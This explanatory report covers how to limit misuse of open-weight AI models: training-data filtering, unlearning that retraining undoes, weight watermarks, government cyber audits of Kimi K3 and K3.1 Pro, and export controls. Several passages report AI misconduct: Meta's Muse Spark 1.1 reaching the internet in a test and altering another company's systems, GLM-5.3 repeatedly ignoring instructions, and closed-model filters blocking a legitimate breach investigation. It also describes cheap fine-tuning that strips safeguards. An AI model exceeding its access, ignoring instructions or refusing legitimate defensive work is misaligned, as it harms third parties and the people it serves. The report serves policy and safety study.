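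Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so most of the sorting has to use little compute. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents related to biological threats, then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% contained too few of them to need a closer look and went straight into the training set.

Ordinary biology texts also use words like "pathogen", so the researchers trained a small classifier on 198,184 examples, some labelled by experts, to check the remaining 8%. The classifier estimated how likely each document was to contain the unwanted material, and the researchers left out those that scored above a threshold.

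They compared several versions of the filter. The strictest skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the search for key terms caught. Another used this strict rule for the first 500 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of training, but added the classifier for the last 50 billion, which included more specialist text. In that last stage, the classifier reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

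Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed to train a model, even in its most demanding version. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, compared with about 120 billion for gpt-oss-120b.

### What the filtered models had not learned

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the original questions by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the others.

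| Score (%) | No filter | Strict filter throughout | Strict filter, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biological threats, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing when they had to rate answers separately. On the multiple-choice version, they lost only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Their general ability barely changed, and the version with the classifier scored slightly higher on average. But these are broad tests of small models and could miss damage to the advanced knowledge that a professional biologist would want.

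### How long the ignorance lasted

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using 305 million tokens of text on biological threats. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores either, but it quickly undid the safeguards added to other models after training. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own work is therefore less likely to make it dangerous by accident.

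Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one attack of ten thousand steps would cost less than $100 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They expect the bottleneck to be good training material rather than the number of steps. Developing the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, even though they cover only fairly harmless knowledge.

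That expense would probably stop most people working alone. But once one group has collected the material or retrained a model, it can post the result for everyone else, as already happens with stripped models.

### Looking up the answer

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 test questions, each with a summary of a scientific paper, and the summary contained the answer. When given the summaries, the filtered models did well. The same would apply to a document that a user pastes into the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool.

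O'Brien and colleagues think a model would add little in such cases, because a person who can search for the right paper can also read it. This is persuasive when the answer is a single fact in one paper, but less so when an AI agent can find 50 papers and explain to a beginner how they fit together.

The researchers also tried adding circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles how a model processes text on a chosen subject. It made the models much worse at using the summaries, and models with both safeguards resisted the attacks best overall. But no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the text. Teaching the models false facts about biological threats did not help and often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at spotting plausible answers.

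### Removing knowledge after training

A developer has to filter the data before the most expensive part of training. If it finds unwanted knowledge in a finished model, it would much rather remove that knowledge than retrain the model from scratch. Unlearning methods try to do this by adjusting the weights until the model performs badly on one subject but as well as before on everything else. Training for tamper resistance often simulates attacks and adjusts the model until it withstands them.

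Many of these defences have failed under simple attacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. In *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Waterloo and FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 with special defences. After the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 and lost no more than 10% of its general ability.

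Hossain and colleagues add that the results of earlier papers were hard to compare because they used different attacks and measures. Many also reported far more resistance than outside testers could confirm.

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, looked for a method that would remove one ability, withstand retraining and leave related abilities intact. None of the methods they tested did all three. The tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as capital cities and the programming language Perl.

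Two of their models refused all 159 geography questions, including "What is the capital of Canada?" But the models still had most of the knowledge. When the researchers made the questions multiple choice, the models picked the right answer about 91% of the time.

The cleanest way to make the model forget Perl was to change just one of its 36 layers, but eight training examples then restored at least half of the lost performance. Changing every layer often damaged the model's ability to write Bash, another programming language, before it had forgotten enough Perl. Models trained against one kind of attack withstood it well, but a different kind defeated all of them within eight steps.

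Proud and Fram conclude that developers cannot yet rely on unlearning alone to show that an open-weight model is safe. Their largest model had 8 billion weights. Results might differ for larger models, but Proud and Fram give no reason to expect that.

### Larger models and newer methods

*Deep Ignorance* tested only one size of model, but later studies suggest that filtering removes more ability from larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models of up to 1.8 billion weights. They filtered individual tokens, so a biology article could stay in the training set without its medical passages. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents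 instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing.

Rathi and Radford also found that, after refusal training, their token-filtered models were better at refusing medical questions than the unfiltered one. This answers a common worry about filtering, that a model may need to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse requests about it.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that the gap also widens with size in models of up to 5 billion weights. Their alternative to filtering keeps knowledge of each sensitive subject in a removable module. One model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved scientists.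 Removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and was much harder to reverse by retraining than unlearning was. However, the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens to train on.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that reserves part of the weights for a sensitive subject. It could help with documents a filter misses, because the model tends to store what it learns from them in the reserved part even when they are unlabeled.

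A larger gap in ability between filtered and unfiltered models does not necessarily take more text to close. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. The smallest model needed about 130,000 tokens, while the largest, with nine times as many weights, needed about 100,000, roughly the length of a short book.

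Glarou and Jaggi got a much better result by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting these documents. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, over 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but an attacker could still supply that with about 20 short books. Filtering also weakens the model in neighbouring subjects. With filtering alone, the largest model's performance on biology questions worsened by about a third as much as its performance on medical ones.

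These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the studies measured different things. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical articles much sooner than it can answer difficult questions about them. Developers testing a filter's durability should therefore measure the ability that would matter to an attacker.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, did something close to this with protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations. The researchers left virus proteins out of the training data for models of up to 3 billion weights. The filtered models became worse at several tasks involving virus proteins but performed about as well on other proteins, and the difference grew with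 model size. However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the losses, and the models' predictions for some other families hardly changed.

Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing, but even the largest needed only about $80 worth. Protein sequences are available from public databases, so an attacker would not face the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on, which was expensive training material.

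### What developers have done

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic in August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model kept its useful abilities. Its accuracy advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities fell by 33%, a real reduction that still left two thirds of the advantage.

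Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have also reported looking into filtering, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's study of gpt-oss found one form of filtering ineffective. But O'Brien and colleagues complain that no leading developer has given precise details of what and how much it removed, or how it checked the results. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's filter was poor or filtering works less well on a larger and more capable model.

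Developers of biological models rely on filtering to prevent misuse, as Wei, Siegel and Henderson note in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, according to Maiwald and colleagues. Outside researchers later improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities by training it on the missing genomes.

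Developers also have a commercial reason to filter lightly. Work in biology and chemistry is among the most valuable uses of AI, and a filter strict enough to make a strong model useless for weapons could also make it much less useful for developing vaccines. Competitors that do not filter would then have the better product.

### Why filtering would not stop fraud or surveillance

Filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering worked for biological threats, while attempts to filter out toxic text have not made models reliably safer. A model needs technical facts to give good advice on a pathogen but not to write an insult. Bengio and colleagues write that filtering may do more to prevent complex harms, such as help with weapons, than simple ones, such as offensive text.

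Most of the misuse in the earlier cases depends on general skills. The "Date Bait" scammers needed flirtatious messages, translations between Chinese and Indonesian, and help with their accounts. Chinese police wanted their reports edited. Sorting posts for a censor takes much the same skill as sorting complaints for a shop. To remove these abilities, a developer would have to leave love stories, bilingual texts and office paperwork out of the training data, and few people would want the resulting model.

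A developer could delete fraud manuals from the training data, but the scammers already knew how their scam worked. Deleting the manuals would also make the model worse at warning a victim who described the scam and asked whether it was genuine.

Hacking is a harder case because it requires technical knowledge that defenders also need to protect their systems. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Terrorism involves both specialized knowledge and general abilities. A filter could make a model less helpful with biological weapons, but it could hardly remove the ability to plan a journey or advise someone on avoiding surveillance.

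Filtering is therefore mainly a safeguard against rare attacks that could kill very large numbers of people. It would have made little difference to the fraud and repression that investigators have documented.

### Watermarks in the weights

A watermark in AI-generated text is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers do not notice but a detector can recognise. A closed service can add it as the model writes, but the developer of an open-weight model has to train the pattern into the weights. A watermark could help investigators work out which model wrote a piece of propaganda or a phishing email, although it does not prevent misuse.

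The watermark can fade when users modify the model for ordinary reasons. *MarkTune* (2025) measured how often a detector recognised watermarked text when set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake.

| Change to the model | Watermarked text detected |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| Quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) | 75.4% |
| Pruning (removing some of the weights) | 83.8% |
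| Merging with another model | 58.4% |

The text remained almost as good after each change. *OpenStamp* (2026) also examined instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. After this training, a watermark can stay strong in general text but weaken in answers to instructions, which are what most users want. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports a method that survives merging better than an earlier one without making the original model worse. Someone trying to remove a watermark can do more than users who weaken it by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that people can strip or circumvent any label built into the weights.

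Even a good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which 1,000 come from a quantised copy of a watermarked model. At *MarkTune*'s rates, the detector would find 754 of those 1,000 but also flag 9,990 other posts. The detector would be more useful for checking a group of accounts that investigators already suspected, because they could look for the watermark across hundreds of posts.

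The CopyCop propaganda network would have been a good candidate for such a check. But it used uncensored versions of Llama 3, so a watermark would have had to survive the changes that the makers of those versions made to the weights. The watermark would also have identified only the model, which thousands of other people could have downloaded. Propagandists who knew about the watermark could have switched to an older model without one.

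### The UK AI Security Institute's ranking

In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published its researchers' ratings of how important different methods are for managing the risks of open-weight models. Two of the methods they considered most important were curating the training data, which includes filtering it, and full-access audits, in which outside testers can modify the model as an attacker would. The Institute described the ratings as best guesses that future research could change.

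| Method | The Institute's assessment |
|---|---|
| Curating training data | Among the most important; hard to do well at scale |
| Full-access audits | Among the most important; should include the worst case after hostile fine-tuning |
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Attackers can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples |
| Watermarks and other ways of tracing models | People can get around them with some effort, but they can help like fingerprints in a criminal case |
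| Filters published alongside the model | Trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unsophisticated users |
| Releasing in stages | Lets the developer watch for problems before full release |
| Withdrawing a model | Cannot recall copies, but can slow their spread |

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had helped to write *Deep Ignorance*, which came out the same month, so they were not neutral judges of filtering. But the Institute has since published less favourable evidence too. In October 2026 it summarised the protein study as showing that filtering was effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

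This weakens the case for relying on filtering, though filtering may still rank above unlearning and tamper-resistant training, which have done worse in most direct comparisons. It also makes audits more important, because a developer that has filtered its data still needs to know how quickly someone could teach the model the material it removed.

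## Kimi K3: government testing before an irreversible release

An audit can only change a developer's mind about publishing a model if it comes before the weights are public. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had about a week to audit Moonshot AI's new model, Kimi K3. Moonshot began offering it as a hosted service on 16 July and set a deadline of 27 July for publishing the weights. The agencies released their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They did not say whether Moonshot should publish the weights, and Moonshot later published them.

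Moonshot probably had a commercial reason not to wait. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, demand for K3 overwhelmed the company's computing capacity within three days, and it stopped accepting new subscriptions. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot was turning away.

### Two hacking tests

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets partial credit as it progresses from reaching the faulty code, to crashing the program, to running any code at all (arbitrary code execution), which would let an attacker take over the target.

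K3 never reached that stage, so its 32% score came entirely from partial progress. It still beat GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network. According to TechInformed, it first explores the network and breaks into web applications, then steals passwords, moves between machines and finally takes data. The later steps are longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that completes half the steps has probably done less than half the work.

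The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the closed models' average score on ExploitBench.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
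| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 in 10 attempts | None reported | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two strongest |

Ten attempts are too few to show how reliable K3 is, because one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But even a 10% rate could be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company they break into, since ten attempts on similar networks would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

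K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot's training method may explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so that output would have contained little about hacking. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects instead that Moonshot tuned K3 to do well on popular tests, which made it somewhat worse at other tasks. Either could be true, but Moonshot's next model no longer had this weakness.

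### What the tests left out

Nobody was defending the simulated network. The test did not penalize K3 for actions that would have set off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through the network. A real security team might have stopped it early.

The agencies also ran only a few tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone. They tested the model more or less as Moonshot served it, whereas OpenAI tested a version of gpt-oss retrained for hacking before it released the model. Anyone with enough computing power can now retrain K3 for hacking, so the July results may understate what an attacker could do with it.

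The agencies turned off the safeguards on the American models to measure their maximum ability. That is a sensible way to compare ability, but it overstates how far behind K3 would be for a criminal, who would have to get past the safeguards on a closed service. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) compares models with their providers' safeguards on. Three open-weight models completed about 60% of the risky hacking tasks, more than any of the closed models. Of the closed models' 5,614 recorded refusals, 99.5% came from the provider's filters or from the service switching to another model, rather than from the models themselves. Someone who downloads a model's weights can avoid both. A host can still run filters, and all ten refusals recorded for one of the other models, MiMo V2.6 Pro, came from its host's filter.

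K3 refuses many harmful requests in conversation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a rival open model, gives it 0.975 out of 1 for safety over several turns of a chat. But a good chat safety score is weak evidence of what a model will do when someone sets it to work on a network. Better refusals would not have helped much after the model was published, since users can remove them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

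Shortly before the K3 results, AISI had published its first public estimate of the gap, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model that had performed about as well and compared their release dates. The tests included longer simulated attacks, such as The Last Ones, and 70 short tasks. The short tasks ranged from ones suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones suitable for an expert with more than ten years' experience.

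| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate of the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The estimate is for the best open-weight model, the relevant one for an attacker who can choose any of them. AISI is less certain of the longer lag on simulated networks because it has fewer of them than short tasks. The lag also depends on what is measured. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a CAISI estimate that covers general ability as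 well as hacking.

Defenders can use the lag to prepare. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and a software company could have started using it that month to look for flaws in its own products. GLM-5.2, which did about as well on the short tasks, came out in June, so the company would have had four months to find and fix them before attackers could search with a comparable model that nobody monitors. Four months may be enough to repair a website, but probably not to replace all the old machines in a hospital.

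The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run of The Last Ones, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, although it would get less far each time. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and costs will differ for people who run the models on their own machines.

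The lag helps only defenders who have access to the closed model. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos models. While that order applied, a French hospital could not have used Mythos to prepare for an open-weight model of similar ability.

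### Open weights for defenders

Hugging Face disclosed its July break-in on the day Moonshot launched K3. Its staff had turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted models blocked their investigation. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the order of events, determine which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

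This is the same model that got only a third of the way through The Last Ones on average. Reading the record of an attack is evidently easier than carrying one out, so an open-weight model can be useful to defenders before it is very dangerous in attackers' hands. That is a good argument for publishing models like GLM-5.2. The argument is weaker for a model that is much better at hacking, because defenders who want to read logs privately can keep using the older one.

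Finding flaws is different, because defenders and attackers need much the same skill. *CyberDualEval* found that the three open-weight models completed between 62% and 68% of the legitimate security tasks and mostly did better than the closed ones. The closed models' filters also interfered with legitimate work. AISI adds that security teams can rely on a model they run themselves, because the provider cannot change or withdraw it. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

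Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in the matter, thinks models like K3 undermine most current ideas about AI policy, because those ideas assume that a few companies control the most powerful models. Clark also expects such models to bring a boom in entrepreneurship, and could be right about both.

### The successor

In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, and this time it tried to limit the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtering doubled the failure rate, but K3.1 Pro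 still scored higher than its predecessor.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A developer can meet that standard and still give everyone abilities that only closed models had before. That is roughly what happened, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI compared the two models on three new simulated networks in December, about a month after Moonshot published the weights. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June.

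*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test networks. The easiest, "Doing Life", is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, and the model starts inside it. In the advanced version, the model starts outside, with no password and only a vulnerable website to attack. "Zero Energy" has no known way in.

| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
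|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Complete attack in 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | None; reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | None in 12 attempts | None in 12 attempts |

The differences between the models are too small to be meaningful, but both can evidently get past ordinary antivirus software. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed attempts cost about the same, each success on Doing Life would cost an attacker about $140. As in July, there were no active defenders, and AISI did not test the ability to develop exploits, which had been K3's weakest area.

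AISI had turned off Mythos 5's safeguards, but it did not have to do anything to K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks. Moonshot had evidently relied on the filtered training data, and an attacker could try to get around this by retraining the model on hacking material, much of which is freely available.

K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag was still within AISI's range. But attackers now get a much more capable model when the lag ends, because closed models improved so much in the spring of 2026. Closed models have kept improving since then, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every run it completed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027.

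Z.AI also publishes models like Moonshot's. After Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

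### Attacks outside the laboratory

By early December, little more than four months after Moonshot published the weights, no criminal use of K3 had been publicly documented. This is only weak evidence that nobody has misused it.

Hackers have used other models whose weights are public. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models to attack organisations in Asia. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and for writing malware. The increase may also have other causes, and the attackers may have used DeepSeek's hosted service instead of running the models privately.

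K3's size limits who can run it privately. It has about 23 times as many weights as gpt-oss-120b. Even at half a byte per weight, K3 would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most criminals would have to rent machines or pay a company to host the model.

Moonshot has some influence over those hosts. K3's licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, but some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use these agreements to require hosts to filter hacking requests and keep records. If a host broke its agreement, Moonshot could sue but could not cut off the host's access to the model.

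## Controls on publishing, hosting and exporting open weights

Neither of the agencies that tested Kimi K3 could have stopped Moonshot from publishing it. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could have blocked it but evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. The United States, China and the EU all want some control over powerful models, but none of them bans publication outright.

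### The American review and its exemption

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that allows the government to examine some AI models up to 30 days before release, if their developers agree. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies how the review would work. The plan exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, cited people familiar with the plan in *White House AI Review Excludes US Open-Weight Models* (2026). They said the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking or cyber-defence abilities, though an exempt model might face review later if its abilities jumped.

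*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what insiders told reporters, and even the companies may disagree with the White House about what counts as state of the art. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from the left and right that wants the framework published. The White House had left most open-source developers out of its preview.

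In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. They were reacting to officials' hints that the government might restrict Chinese open models, which it alleged had been trained on the output of American ones. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks the government should test them like any others.

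During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta intends to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and under the exemption the government might not review that version because its weights will be public. Review matters more for open-weight models, since Meta could still repair or withdraw a closed model after release.

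Developers can test an open model with its refusals already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy's reply, that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, is a weaker answer.

### The order to Anthropic

The government had been much stricter with two closed models that June. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Lawfare, a legal website, reports that the department was worried about a possible way around the models' hacking safeguards. The licence requirement was the first US export control applied to an AI model rather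 than to chips.

The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, advertising it as a model that any company could download and run. But GLM-5.2 did much worse at hacking than the best American models in the tests published that July, so it was not an equal substitute.

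The order worked in the narrow sense that Anthropic could switch the models off within hours. It would have had almost no effect if Anthropic had published the weights.

### What export law leaves out

American export rules do not cover published software or technology. The Commerce Department kept this exclusion when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule controlled the weights of advanced models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, unless the weights were published. According to National Law Review, the rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing than the most advanced published model. Each larger open release could therefore have exempted more closed models.

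This makes some sense, because a licence requirement is of little use for a file that anyone can download. But developers decide whether to publish, so a company that would have needed a licence to send a dangerous closed model abroad could have avoided the requirement by publishing the model's weights.

The department announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule, two days before the rule was due to take effect. Three months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States should export open-weight models instead of banning them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). But by July 2026, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the government was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. Being listed could make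 it harder for a Chinese developer to buy chips, but would not stop anyone from downloading models it had already published.

A law against publishing weights might also conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should protect free speech either way.

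### Where export controls can still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of their weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The weights themselves are a poor chokepoint. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) points out that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. A copy of a model can reach another country in minutes, while an advanced chip has to be made in a factory and shipped across a border.

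In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, which Chinese companies had been able to avoid by renting chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless they are for American companies. The rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule.

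These controls could delay Moonshot's or DeepSeek's next model, but they don't affect the copies of K3 already in circulation, and they can't catch a customer as small as a fraudster who rents one machine for a week. Smuggling also weakens chip controls against large companies. The US Department of Justice broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that people will get around any single point of control, and recommends several layers, including limits on access to finished models. An article on the website Just Security says that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

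### China's tiers

The Chinese Communist Party has not stopped companies from publishing weights, though many observers expected it to because dissidents might use them. Webster, a China specialist at Stanford University, thinks officials are confident they can prevent such use. People in China have to verify their identity to get online, and the police could probably trace anyone who used a private model to reach a large audience.

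The party also has good reasons to want open models. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that DeepSeek's founder told investors China had only 5% of America's computing power. If a company publishes its weights, developers around the world can improve the model, and Chinese chipmakers can design their products to run it. A senior engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people have enough computing power to run the largest models in a way that would threaten China. Z.AI publishes such models, so its staff are likely to see little risk in doing so.

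Some Chinese scholars want to sort models into tiers. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented one such proposal to a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Under it, developers of basic models would only have to file paperwork, while frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would withhold the most sensitive models or publish them only within strict limits.

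Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the publication of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the ban on models that can find flaws would cover K3 and most other good programming models, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

These proposals are not law, but the Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on the most advanced models. By late July, state television was using a commentary account it runs to explain the idea of tiers to the public.

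Webster suggests that a serious cyberattack involving a Chinese model, or proof that a model had helped someone design a pathogen, could persuade officials to act. Officials could require developers to filter training data instead of banning publication. Some Chinese experts expect American companies to run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a similar release at home. For hacking ability, Beijing would have only a few months. The plan also depends on American companies noticing the danger and telling others about it.

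### The October draft

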